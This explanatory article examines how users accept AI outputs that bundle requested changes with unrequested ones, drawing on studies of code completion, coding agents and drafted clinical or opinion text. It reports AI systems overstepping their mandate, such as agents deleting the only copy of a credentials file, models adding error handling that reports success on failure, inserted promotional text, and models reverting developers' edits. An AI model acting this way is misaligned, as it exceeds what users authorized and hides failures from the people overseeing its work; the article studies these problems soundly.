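# Partial Acceptance of AI Outputs and the Unreviewed Content That Comes With It

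## How a wanted output carries unwanted content

AI tools that write code, draft text or carry out tasks often return more than the user asked for. A user who asks for a bug fix may get other code changes with it, and one who asks for a clearer paragraph may get one that is clearer but argues something slightly different. People who want one part of such an output frequently accept all of it because that is easiest. The rest then stays in their program, their letter or their patient's record, whether or not anybody read it. Researchers have studied parts of this process under names including over-editing, overreliance and overeager behavior.

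### A bug fix with something else in it

Suppose a developer has a function that saves a list of invoices to a database, but its loop stops one step early and skips the last invoice. Fixing this off-by-one error requires changing one number. The developer asks an AI model to fix the bug, and the model returns the whole function rewritten. The loop now reaches the last invoice, but the model has also wrapped the database call in code that catches any failure, writes a warning to a log and reports success anyway. When a save fails, the program now continues without the invoice, whereas before it stopped and somebody noticed.

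The returned function is a *bundle*, an AI output that the tool offers as one thing to accept and that contains both what the user wanted and other content. The new error handling is an *unrequested addition*, content in the bundle that the user did not ask for. Such additions can be useful, harmless or harmful, and this one could pass for an improvement on a quick read. The *unit of acceptance* is the smallest piece that the interface lets the user accept or reject separately. If the user can only accept or reject the whole function, they cannot accept the fix without the error handling.

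*Partial acceptance* means taking an output while intending to keep only part of it. The developer might copy only the corrected loop, or accept the function and then restore the old error handling. If the developer does neither and never looks at the new error handling, it becomes *unreviewed content*, which is content that stays in the user's work, or that a machine carries out, without the user examining it.

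The invoice function is an invented example, and real models have made larger unrequested changes. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave models a short Python function with an off-by-one bug that a one-line change repairs. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation, type conversion, handling for missing values and resampling of a curve. The long patch and the one-line patch pass the same five tests, so a developer who relied on the tests would have no reason to look further. In another repair, GPT-5.5 fixed a script that records processor use but also changed its output file from one record per line to a single array. That version passed its tests too, though any program that reads the file line by line could break.

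Changes to error handling deserve particular suspicion. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, gives a code example much like the invoice function, in which a failed save still returns an "ok" status. Parris then ran a rule-based scanner over 955 files attributed to AI and 955 human-control files. It flagged 0.435 serious problems of this general kind per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the control group. Parris wrote the rules to look for this pattern, and some quiet failure handling is deliberate, so the gap is suggestive at best. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) provides independent support. It studied pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review before joining a project) by coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands over many steps. Of 475 merged pull requests, 214 changed between submission and merging. Bug fixes were the most common type of revision, and they typically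 repaired error handling that treated serious failures as recoverable.

A request can cover changes it doesn't mention. If a fix needs an extra import line, the user has in effect asked for that line too. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) draws the boundary at the user's "effective mandate", which is whatever a reasonable user would think they had authorized. One of its tests is whether that user would be surprised or annoyed on reading all the changes. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark of bug-finding by agents, has a narrower rule for the fixes it admits. It treats an unrelated edit as significant only if the edit changes how the software behaves, so new comments do not count. The new error handling in the invoice function is an addition on either test. Size alone is a poor guide, since an annotator for Zhu and colleagues found that 17 of 100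 unusually large repairs that passed their tests were legitimate alternative fixes.

### Replies and plans

Drafted replies to patients can also carry unwanted content. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study in a Dutch-speaking setting, prints one draft beside the message the clinician sent. The draft stated that norovirus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks and advised the patient to send a sample after that. In a careful case of partial acceptance, the clinician kept the three-week figure, moved the test to four weeks after the illness, and added what would follow from a high result. In clinical notes, the unwanted content is sometimes too much certainty. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* reports clinicians replacing definite diagnostic or causal wording with more qualified language.

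Some unwanted content cannot be separated from the output the user wanted. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, imagine a user who writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalizing education, clicks a button to improve the post, and gets back a call to "embrace the potential of AI". The user wanted livelier prose and got it, along with a stronger opinion. Accepting the edit in smaller pieces, even word by word, would not separate the two, because the same words make the prose livelier and the opinion stronger.

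For an agent, the bundle is a list of steps. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues asked four agent products to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were trash, and another held the only copy of a live service's credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the credentials file. If such an agent had presented its plan first, the plan would have listed three deletions, two of them wanted, and one click on "approve" would have covered all three. *Overeager Coding Agents* calls the extra deletion an overeager action, meaning one that falls outside what the user explicitly or implicitly authorized and either changes something or reads something sensitive. Unlike the old code in the invoice function, which a developer can put back later, the credentials file can't be restored because the agent deleted the only copy.

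### Three ways of accepting

Some users accept only the part they want, if the interface lets them accept small enough pieces. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the Tab key accepts a whole suggestion, a shortcut accepts the next word, and a command accepts the next line. Users can only accept these words and lines in order from the start, so a developer who wants the third line without the second has to accept both and then delete the second.

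Some people accept everything and prune later. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI suggestions, often thought of suggestions as template text they could modify, which appeared to make them more willing to accept them. Something similar may happen in code. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports that returning users deleted 18.16% of the suggestions they had accepted. The researchers guessed that people accept first and read afterwards because grey preview text is hard to review, but they could not confirm this. Clinicians in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* also described trimming small expansions that had accumulated in the drafts.

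Developers may prune AI-generated code less often than they intend to. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) followed 1,141 developers and found that they mostly left an accepted completion intact or removed it altogether.

The remaining users accept everything without looking. In programming, this is usually called "vibe coding", which *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) defines as accepting code after watching what the program does, without checking it against an explicit specification. A developer working this way would run the invoice function, see the last invoice appear and move on. They would not notice the new error handling until a save failed.

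These behaviors are hard to tell apart in usage logs. If the rewritten function is still there a week later, the developer may have read every line of it or none. Retention, the share of accepted AI content still present at a later time, cannot show that anyone read the content. People may also keep content they have read and object to. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote political opinion paragraphs with and without AI. The writers objected to many of the ways in which the AI distorted how they came across, but they still preferred the AI-assisted text, even when the researchers had made them aware of the distortions.

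### Where harmful additions come from

Many harmful additions start with the model, which makes a mistake or produces too much. Zhu and colleagues think models treat a repair request as a request for robust code. Parris explains the error-handling pattern differently, suggesting that human raters punish a crash more than a quietly wrong result, so training on their ratings favors code that hides failure. The file comparison is consistent with this explanation but does not test it.

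An attacker can also plant content. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or tool output, and the model acts on them. Qu and colleagues distinguish this from overeager actions, which occur on harmless requests with no attacker involved.

Finally, whoever configures the model can give it a slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X that uses the Grok model to add context to users' posts. On abortion, the added context agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice posts, and the researchers traced the difference to one guideline that X gives the model.

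*Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (Windows Central, 2026) reports a cruder case, which surfaced in March 2026. A developer's teammate asked Copilot, the coding assistant of the code-hosting site GitHub, to correct a typo in a pull request. Copilot corrected it and also added a line to the description promoting itself and another company's app, Raycast. A search found more than 11,000 instances of the same text. GitHub's Martin Woodward denied that this was advertising and blamed a "programming logic issue" that had put a product tip in the wrong place. According to TechSpot, a GitHub product manager told users that the tips were there to help developers learn new ways to use the agent. GitHub then removed the tips.

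Users cannot easily tell whether unwanted content comes from a model's error, an attacker or a configured slant. Windows Central at first said that Raycast's own extension might have inserted the text. The source matters when estimating risk. A model's stray errors have no consistent direction, but an attacker chooses the harm and has good reason to hide it. A configured slant pushes all users the same way, so its effects can add up even when the shift is too small for any one user to care about.

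### How much harm gets through

A small calculation ties these pieces together. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers come from no study. Let n be the number of unrequested additions in a bundle, q the chance that each one is harmful, r the share of them that the user examines, and d the chance that the user spots a harmful one on examining it. The user removes whatever they spot. The expected number of harmful additions that the user keeps is then

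n · q · (1 − r · d)

Here n·q is the number of harmful additions that arrive, and r·d is the fraction that the user catches. With n = 5, q = 0.02, r = 0.5 and d = 0.6, the result is 0.07 per bundle, or seven harmful additions for every hundred bundles. Halving n reduces this to 0.035, while examining every addition reduces it to 0.04. On these numbers, having the model add half as much protects the user slightly better than having the user read everything, and it takes none of the user's time. Reading everything becomes the better protection once the user spots more than two-thirds of the harmful additions they examine (d > 2/3). If users resemble the writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues, who noticed problems and kept the text anyway, the effective value of d is lower than the fraction of problems they notice.

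The calculation assumes that additions are independent, that each has the same chance of being harmful, and that what the user chooses to examine is unrelated to what is harmful. If harmful additions merely cluster, the average stays the same, but the harm is concentrated in fewer, worse bundles. Selective reading changes the average. A developer who goes straight to the suspicious lines will accept less harmful content than the formula predicts, while an attacker who plants content where nobody looks will cause more to be accepted. The formula also omits cases in which two changes are safe separately but harmful together.

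### Why accepting everything can look cheaper

People seem to decide whether to examine a bundle partly by weighing the effort against the benefit. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's explanations were easier to check, and fewer when a correct answer paid more. On easy mazes, where explanations saved little effort, they made no difference.

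The same reasoning can be written for bundles, again as an illustration. Let q̂ be the chance of harm that the user believes in, h the cost to the user of one harmful addition, c the cost of examining one addition, and s the cost of separating the wanted part from the rest. Accepting everything unread looks cheaper than checking everything when

n · q̂ · h · d < n · c + s

The left side is the harm that the user expects checking to prevent, and the right side is the time checking takes. With n = 5 and d = 0.6 still, q̂ = 0.02 and h = 60 minutes, checking saves 3.6 minutes on average. If each addition takes one minute to examine and separating the parts takes two, checking takes 7 minutes, so a user who accepts everything without checking is making a sensible decision.

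| Minutes to examine one addition (c) | Minutes to separate the parts (s) | Cost of checking | Worth it for a saving of 3.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | No |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | No |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | Yes |

In this example, neither improvement is enough alone. If an interface splits the bundle perfectly but each piece takes as long to read as before, the decision stays the same.

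The maze experiments support the general form of this inequality but none of its numbers, because each maze came with a single answer to accept or reject. Applying the inequality to agents requires a further inference. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a reviewer who skims a diff (the lines added and removed between two versions of a file) as making the same kind of decision, weighing the benefit of closer review against the effort it takes. It also warns that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing suggestions apply to autonomous actions.

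The user's belief q̂ can also stay wrong. Suppose the true chance of harm is 5%. Checking would then take 7 minutes and save 9 on average, but a user who believes the chance is 2% will not check, and so will not find out. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates this problem with people who solve a task alone, accept an AI answer, or verify it with extra effort. Only verification shows them how good the answer was, while unverified use gives a weaker signal that leans towards optimism. This is an assumption of the model, not a finding about people, but it is plausible for the invoice function, which looks fine until a save fails.

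The calculations so far assume that the user bears the harm, but it often falls on others, such as the accounts team that is missing an invoice, the patient who follows the advice, or the people who read the post. The user's own h is then only a fraction of the total. In the favorable last row of the table, a user who bears less than about 69% of the harm goes back to accepting everything. In the first row, suppose that each harmful addition takes up 600 minutes in all, of which the user bears 60. Checking would prevent 36 minutes of harm for 7 minutes of work, but it would save the user only 3.6 minutes, so the user has no selfish reason to check. Faster checking narrows the gap between the user's interest and everyone's, but doesn't close it. A model that adds less lowers the expected harm no matter who bears it.

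## Inline code completion before and after the Tab key

The most familiar bundle in programming is the gray text that an editor shows ahead of the cursor. When a developer pauses while typing, the completion tool sends the surrounding code and context from other open files to a language model, and the editor displays the model's continuation. The text doesn't enter the file until the developer presses Tab. Pressing Escape or typing anything that differs from the suggestion dismisses it. In VS Code, the suggestion may be the rest of a line or a whole new block.

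### What one keystroke accepts

Most current editors also have a key for accepting only part of a suggestion. Microsoft added two such keys to Visual Studio in August 2025, and its *Better Control over Your Copilot Code Suggestions* (2025) presents them as an alternative to accepting the whole suggestion and editing it afterwards. JetBrains' *Full Line code completion*, a help page for the IntelliJ IDEA editor, lists similar keys, as does *Tab completion* for Cursor, an editor built around AI. GitHub publishes Copilot's default keys for several other editors.

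| Editor | Whole suggestion | Next word | Next line |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code with Copilot | Tab | Ctrl+Right | Menu command, no default key |
| Visual Studio with Copilot | Tab | Ctrl+Right | Ctrl+Down |
| IntelliJ IDEA, Full Line completion | Tab | Ctrl+Right | End |
| Cursor | Tab | Ctrl+Right | None listed |
| Eclipse with Copilot | Tab | Ctrl+Right | None listed |
| Xcode with Copilot (Mac) | Option+Tab | None listed | Tab, first line only |

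Xcode is the only tool in the table where a developer who presses Tab out of habit gets one line instead of the whole suggestion. The developer has to hold Option even to see the rest.

The keys for accepting part of a suggestion can also be hard to find. In *Accept next word shortcut not working*, a thread on Cursor's forum, Noah asked why the word key did nothing and learned that it depends on a setting called "Partial Accepts". These keys also accept text only in order, so a developer accepting the invoice function line by line would have to accept the start of the new error handling before reaching the database call.

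None of these vendors' help pages gives figures for how often people use the word and line keys. The closest evidence comes from *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at one company. The company's logs recorded what fraction of each suggestion the developer accepted. Each developer's average fraction correlated so strongly with their plain acceptance rate (above 0.8) that the researchers dropped it from their prediction model as redundant. This would be expected if nearly every acceptance took the whole suggestion, but also if all the developers kept about the same share of the suggestions they accepted, so it is weak evidence that partial acceptance is rare.

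Tab can now accept more kinds of changes. VS Code and Cursor predict a developer's next edit as well as the next piece of text, and the predicted edit can change several existing lines or apply elsewhere in the file. Cursor's predictions can also change other files and add missing import statements. The only controls listed for these edits in VS Code's instructions are Tab to accept and Escape to dismiss.

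### Accepting first and checking later

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed picture of what programmers do around a suggestion. The researchers recorded 21 programmers using the August 2022 version of Copilot for about 12 minutes on an assigned task. Each programmer then watched the recording and labeled each segment with one of twelve activities. The participants were recruited through mailing lists inside one large organization. Of the 21, 11 had never used Copilot before and 19 worked in Python. Models and editors have changed since, so the study's percentages describe only that tool and those programmers.

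Thinking about and verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Another of the twelve activity labels, "deferring thought for later", meant accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it and planning to verify it afterwards. Participants used this label 61 times. They accepted about 350 of the 1,024 suggestions Copilot showed them, so if each use of the label corresponds to one accepted suggestion, roughly one in six acceptances came before full verification.

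When participants accepted a suggestion and deferred verifying it, they went straight on to verify it 53.2% of the time. They had a 53% chance of editing a deferred suggestion, compared with 18% for one they had verified first. A log that ends at the Tab key leaves out most of this work. Verification time for deferred suggestions averaged 3.25 seconds counting only the time before acceptance, and 15.21 seconds including the time after it. Even when participants had verified a suggestion before accepting it, they verified it again afterward 19% of the time.

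The deferred suggestions were not significantly longer than the others. Mozannar and colleagues give two other reasons why programmers deferred them. First, some programmers wanted to see the code in the editor's usual colors, which the gray preview lacked. This reason is weaker now that VS Code has a setting that colors the preview. Second, Copilot sometimes suggested code one line at a time, and a line could call a function that did not exist yet. The programmer could not judge the line until Copilot had written the function, so it was reasonable to accept several lines and check them together. Smaller units of acceptance may therefore not solve the problem.

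The study does not show how often people accepted code and never checked it. Its definition of deferral included a plan to verify the code later, and it had no label for accepting code with no intention of looking at it. Participants were also labeling their own behavior for a researcher, which gave them some incentive to remember having a plan.

### Trimming after acceptance

When programmers check a completion only after accepting it, they often delete parts of it then. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (Javahar, Budhrani and colleagues, 2025) studied students using Amazon's completion tool, now called Amazon Q. Ten undergraduates first recorded their screens while they worked, which gave the researchers a list of behaviors to look for. Ten other students, nine of them graduate students, then worked on Python tasks at three levels of difficulty while a plugin logged changes to the text.

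Participants commonly accepted the end of a line and then refined parts of it. Runs of single-letter deletions made up 29% of the logged actions in the easiest tasks and 23% in each of the others, though the plugin counted all backspacing, including over text people had typed themselves. One participant accepted the suggested line "Write a program that prints your favorite color", deleted backwards until only "Write a program tha" remained, and typed a different request. The participant knew the suggestion was mostly wrong but accepted it because its opening was useful. The line was a comment meant as an instruction to the tool, so accepting it added no unwanted code. AWS's *Using shortcut keys* now lists a next-word key for Amazon Q, which would have produced the same opening in about four presses.

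The researchers then checked which of the tool's suggested lines appeared in the files that students submitted. For lines of code, they found 237 of 613 in the first pair of tasks (39%), 260 of 452 in the second (58%) and 314 of 487 in the third (about 65%). Javahar and colleagues suggest that students grew more comfortable with the tool, or relied on it more as the work got harder. The study can't separate these explanations, because the tasks got harder as the students gained experience. It also puts altered and deleted lines in one category, so a line in which a student renamed a variable would count the same as one the student deleted.

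All twenty participants were computer science students at one university, and the plugin had to infer which text came from the AI. Some participants have no recorded interactions for some tasks, either because they took no suggestions or because the logging failed. In the published tables, one participant's counts for the second and third tasks match in all eleven categories, which looks like a copying error.

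In a larger classroom study, students often edited suggestions right after accepting them, even though each suggestion was a single line. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) logged 55 students in an introductory programming course as they worked on one Java problem. On average, each student accepted 17.1 suggestions with Tab and left them alone, accepted another 17.7 and edited them immediately, and immediately deleted only 0.6 in full. The first two counts varied widely between students, with standard deviations of about 30. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong, which would have prompted extra edits.

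### What developers keep

Liang and colleagues, whose study of 1,141 developers came up earlier, followed accepted completions through people's own projects, whereas classroom studies last an afternoon and use set problems. Their dataset, DECODE, draws on a VS Code extension that offers completions from many models and saves the working file whenever its user pauses for a second. They began with 4,110 developers who had accepted completions. For each completion, they gathered later versions of the file and discarded any saved within ten seconds of the previous one. They compared successive versions to find the lines that descended from the completion, and linked these into a trajectory from the accepted completion through each later state. They then used an automatic similarity score to remove snapshots that no longer seemed related to the original.

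This left 5,831 trajectories containing about 53,600 edits. The median trajectory had four snapshots and lasted 49.7 minutes. One of the researchers annotated 125 before-and-after pairs by hand and found that the method had detected 94.7% of the edits.

Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. Editing dropped steeply after those 15 minutes. Most completions ended up either nearly intact or nearly all gone. In 36% of cases, the developer's own additions made up less than 5% of the final code. Removals came after 23.6 minutes on average, quality fixes after 28.3, and changes to what the code does after 59.2, which suggests that developers decided whether to keep a completion before they did much else to it.

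DECODE contains few completions that were only partly kept, which suggests that developers did not routinely accept a whole completion and then cut the parts they had not asked for. The researchers did not record which parts developers wanted, so it is unknown how much unwanted code the kept completions contained. But where a kept completion did include an unrequested addition, the addition probably stayed too.

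The all-or-nothing pattern may be somewhat exaggerated. The similarity filter made an exception for code that had disappeared completely, but it dropped snapshots in which a completion survived in heavily rewritten form, so a trajectory could end at the last recognizable version, before the heaviest rewriting. The claim that developers edit very little also needs some care. The median completion was 97 characters long, but the median edit distance between a completion and its final state was 329. In 64% of the final code snippets, 5% or more of the code was added, though some of it may have come from later AI completions, since the measure counts anything absent from the original one.

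The sample is also limited to developers who installed this extension and agreed to share their code, and to completions they accepted. It includes three programming languages, with Python making up three-quarters of the edits. The study dates from July 2026, but the newest model that supplied completions came out in February 2025, so developers may treat the output of current models differently.

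### When the model puts the code back

An editor that predicts the next edit could, in principle, learn from how developers trim completions, because deleting half of a completion shows which half the developer wanted. Liang and colleagues tested whether models can use such evidence by giving them an accepted completion and the developer's first edit to it, then asking for the final version.

The results on over-editing are exploratory because they come from only 15 Python problems, which the researchers constructed for the purpose. The two best models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 0.71 and 0.69 out of 1. In 71% of their errors, the large general-purpose models undid the developer's edit and returned to something closer to the original completion. They also changed an average of 3.5 lines per problem that should have stayed the same, despite being prompted to make "the minimal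 necessary edits". In one problem, the developer was adding a comment to a nested loop, and DeepSeek-V3.2 removed the comment and rewrote the loop.

Smaller models that the researchers trained on DECODE changed only 1.5 lines unnecessarily, but their best overall score was 0.53. When the developer's edit left the code unfinished, the models completed it incorrectly in 10 of 20 errors and went back to the original completion in another six.

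For partial acceptance, reverting the user's change is the worse mistake. Suppose a developer accepts the rewritten invoice function and deletes its new error handling. A model that reads the deletion as a slip would suggest the error handling again as the next edit, and one Tab press would restore it. The developer would have to reject the same addition twice and might not recognize it the second time. No study cited here measures how often this happens in a working editor.

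### What acceptance rate and retention can show

Companies usually judge completion tools by their acceptance rate. *Mellum* (2025), a paper on JetBrains' completion model, defines it as the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) puts the rate for JetBrains' cloud completions at about 30%, close to the 27.5% it cites for Copilot in 2022.

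The acceptance rate depends heavily on which suggestions a tool shows. Suppose an editor shows 100 suggestions and the developer accepts 30. If a filter hides 40 of the 70 that the developer would have rejected, the acceptance rate rises from 30% to 50%, but the same code enters the file. JetBrains' Full Line completion, for example, tries to filter out the kinds of suggestions that users cancel, or accept and then immediately delete. This may well spare people interruptions, but the resulting rise in the acceptance rate is not evidence of how carefully anyone reads.

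Acceptance also depends on the person. Jiang and colleagues found that developers who had accepted more suggestions in the past tended to be more likely to accept new ones, whereas the length of the suggestion and its similarity to the preceding code made no significant difference. They caution that they could not measure the most important factor, whether the suggestion matched what the developer meant to write. Their evidence comes from 12 projects at one company, so habits may matter less elsewhere.

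The acceptance rate also overstates approval, because people accept code in order to look at it. Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting the suggestions that survive for some period, such as ten minutes. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* reports that users initially accepted 65.9% of suggestions, compared with 49.1% on a stricter measure that takes later editing into account. These users had all joined an early release and agreed to share their data.

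Retention shows what ends up in the program better than acceptance does, but the retention rate depends on the unit measured. If a developer changes one character in an 80-character line, the whole line counts as lost when measuring unchanged lines, but almost all of it counts as kept when measuring characters. Javahar and colleagues matched lines and Liang and colleagues counted characters, so the 65% from one study and the 31% from the other are not comparable.

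Neither measure can be used to determine *r*, the share of additions that the user examines, because a developer who accepts only flawless suggestions and one who never reads any can both have 100% retention. Low retention is more informative. Someone who deletes a completion within minutes has usually noticed something wrong with it, though they may instead have changed plans or dropped the whole file.

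Hutchison and colleagues tested whether students read the suggestions they were given. Without warning the students, they had the tool occasionally suggest a line that conflicted with what the student was trying to do, such as decreasing a counter that should increase. A student who accepted the line and did not immediately change it failed the check. Students who accepted more suggestions with Tab failed far more of these checks (correlation 0.73).

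Part of this correlation is automatic, because failing a check means accepting a bad suggestion, and students who accept more suggestions overall will accept more bad ones. Still, if the frequent accepters had been reading closely, they would have rejected the bad lines. Students who spent longer looking tended to fail fewer checks, but the correlation was weak (−0.26). Students who ran their code more often tended to fail more checks, and the researchers suggest that some accepted suggestions quickly and relied on running the program to find mistakes.

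That strategy can work for a backwards counter, which soon produces a visibly wrong answer, but not for the invoice function's silent error handling.

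## Code changes written by agents

A completion appears at the cursor, so the developer at least knows where to look. A coding agent may edit several files before it presents a diff of everything it changed. An agent fixing the invoice function might correct the loop, add the error handling, adjust two functions that call it, write a test file and update the documentation while the developer is doing something else.

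Diffs written by agents get long quickly. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) split thousands of agents' patches into separate blocks of changed lines. They counted an average of about 4.5 blocks per patch for reported bugs and 28 for longer tasks.

Developers can keep only part of a patch written by an agent. Git, the system most projects use to track changes, lets them leave a file or a single hunk (one contiguous block of changes) out of a commit, which is a saved set of changes. They can also rewrite lines by hand or tell the agent to redo them. A pull request is less flexible because merging it normally takes in everything it contains. A reviewer who wants a loop fix but not the error handling submitted with it has to change the pull request first or ask someone else to.

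### What developers commit

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) followed agent-written code from the agent's first edit to the developer's commit. The developers in the dataset had installed Entire, an open-source tool that records sessions with coding agents and links them to commits. The second version of the dataset, from September 2026, holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. The researchers replayed every edit the agent made, in order, tagged each line as already present or written by the agent, and checked which of the agent's lines were in the commit.

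In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the lines agents produced survived into commits. People deleted 29.8%, and agents overwrote another 8.1%, often because the user had told them to try again. People rewrote the rest, less than 3%, by hand, so they deleted about ten times as many lines as they rewrote. Liang and colleagues saw something similar with completions, which developers mostly kept or removed whole. But SWE-chat counts lines, and a deleted line may come from an abandoned file or from a careful cut inside a change the developer wanted. The deletions do seem to be real, since 92 of the 100 that the researchers checked by hand had not reappeared in the commit in any form.

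The 59.4% figure is probably too high for all agent output, because a developer who throws away everything an agent wrote usually leaves no log. It also covers only the 47.7% of sessions in which the researchers could match lines to commits unambiguously. The first version of the dataset, in April 2026, gave 44.3%. Agents may have improved since then, but the number of projects more than tripled and the mix of agents changed, so the two figures describe different groups of developers.

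In 41.1% of sessions, agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code. Baumann and colleagues call this "vibe coding", but they define it only by who wrote the lines, so it includes sessions where a developer read every line and changed none. In these sessions, 65.0% of the agent's lines survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where people and agents both wrote code. The researchers warn that the higher figure may reflect better-targeted output or less scrutiny, and the data cannot separate the two.

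Some evidence suggests that users were paying attention. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts, and this share was about the same regardless of how much of the code the agent wrote. Some also stopped the agent before it wrote anything. In 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, the agent had just finished a plan, though finishing a plan makes up only 0.1% of agents' actions. However, a user can report that a feature is still broken without opening the diff, so frequent complaints don't show that anyone read the code.

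Baumann and colleagues also checked for security problems with Semgrep, a program that scans code for known risky patterns. They scanned each project before and after a commit and counted the new warnings in the files the commit had changed. Commits that were at least 99% agent-written introduced 0.47 new warnings per thousand added lines, about 3.8 times the rate for commits written entirely by people (0.12). The rate for commits with mixed authorship was 0.15, close to the human rate.

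A Semgrep warning may not be a real vulnerability, and developers may give agents different kinds of software to write than they write themselves. The rate for all commits was 0.13, which suggests that most of the lines came from human-only commits. If many of those lines were copied libraries or generated files, the human rate would be artificially low. The comparison also does not show whether developers requested or read the vulnerable code. Controlled studies of insecure code avoid some of these problems.

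### Testing whether a patch needs each block

Counting the lines that survive does not show which ones the developer needed. To investigate this, Goel and colleagues removed pieces of finished patches to see what broke. They collected 7,660 successful attempts by 18 models, all using GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks based on real issues, and 932 were on DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

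Their method treats each contiguous block of changed lines as a unit and merges blocks that have no more than one unchanged line between them. A new file counts as one block. The researchers restored one block at a time to its original state, left the rest of the patch in place and reran the task's tests. If the tests failed, the patch needed that block. The score for a patch, which they call its necessity precision, is

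NP = number of needed blocks / number of all blocks

The worked example is a function, parse_date, that crashes on an empty string when it should return nothing. An agent's patch has four blocks: a check on the input's type, the fix, a renamed variable and a debugging message. Reverting the fix makes the test fail, but reverting any one of the other three blocks does not affect the test's result, so NP = 1/4.

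The test works only on whole blocks. In the invoice function, the new error handling wraps a database call right beside the corrected loop, so the method would merge the two changes into one block. Reverting that block brings back the bug, so the patch scores a perfect 1 even though it includes the error handling. An addition spread over several blocks can also look more necessary than it is. If an agent adds an unwanted helper function and a line that calls it, removing only the helper crashes the program, so the helper counts as needed.

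Incomplete tests cause the opposite error, because code that the issue called for counts as unneeded if no test exercises it. Goel and colleagues therefore treat the share of unneeded blocks as an upper bound on the true excess. The share is not a strict upper bound on unrequested additions in general, because the two problems above hide some of them.

### What the extra edits are

Agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified were longer than the developers' fixes, mainly because of changes to test files. The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who fixed the issue. Excluding test files lowers the ratio to 1.09, and counting only code blocks lowers it to 0.86. Of the extra edits (all test edits, plus other blocks not needed to pass the tests), 61% were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation and 5% comments or formatting. On the longer DeepSWE tasks, which mostly involve building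 features, code made up 58% of the extra edits.

Many developers would welcome the tests that agents add. When the researchers planted small bugs in the patched code, these tests caught 68% of the bugs, compared with 46% for the tests already in the same files. A reviewer still has to either read the added tests or accept them without review.

On average, 11% of the code blocks in a SWE-bench Verified patch were unneeded. This average weights every patch equally, and a patch with a single code block counts as having no unneeded code by definition. Across all patches combined, about 26% of code blocks were unneeded (3,987 of roughly 15,200). Reviewers will therefore usually find nothing to remove in a small patch but should expect several candidates in a larger one.

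Of the 3,559 unneeded blocks the researchers could test, 89% changed the code's behavior. A language model wrote short scripts that called the changed code, and the researchers compared the results with and without each block. Typical changes included raising an error on similar inputs, or suppressing one, as the invoice function does. The task's own tests also caught fewer bugs in unneeded code, finding 31% of those planted there compared with 83% of those planted in needed code.

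The agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks while making the fix. Only 154 came from steps in which the agent was exploring or debugging. Goel and colleagues had expected much of the excess to be debugging leftovers, which a tool could clean up automatically.

Developers' patches also contain unneeded code, so these findings don't show that agents are worse than people. Under the same tests, developers averaged 0.864 for code blocks and agents averaged 0.887. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers did, four showed no significant difference, and three versions of Google's Gemini Flash left more. Models that solved similar numbers of tasks still differed a great deal. Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Claude Sonnet 5 left 0.34. On DeepSWE, agents and developers again had similar averages, at 0.797 and 0.785.

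The comparison reverses under a stricter check, which also counts a block as needed if it changes behavior in the same way as the developer's patch. This includes code that the issue called for but the tests missed. A third check counts a block as needed if it changes behavior at all.

| A code block is needed if | Developers | Agents | Agents minus developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| the tests fail without it | 0.864 | 0.887 | +2.3 points |
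| the tests fail, or the developer's patch behaves the same way | 0.970 | 0.925 | −4.5 points |
| the tests fail, or behavior changes at all | 0.970 | 0.978 | +0.8 points |

The second check favors developers because it compares their patches with themselves. Any developer block that changes behavior passes automatically, so only code that does nothing can count against them. An agent loses points whenever its code does something the developer's did not, even something a user might like. The reversal therefore shows that agents more often change behavior that the original developer left alone, which is closer to what a person accepting a patch needs to know. It doesn't show that agents write more useless code.

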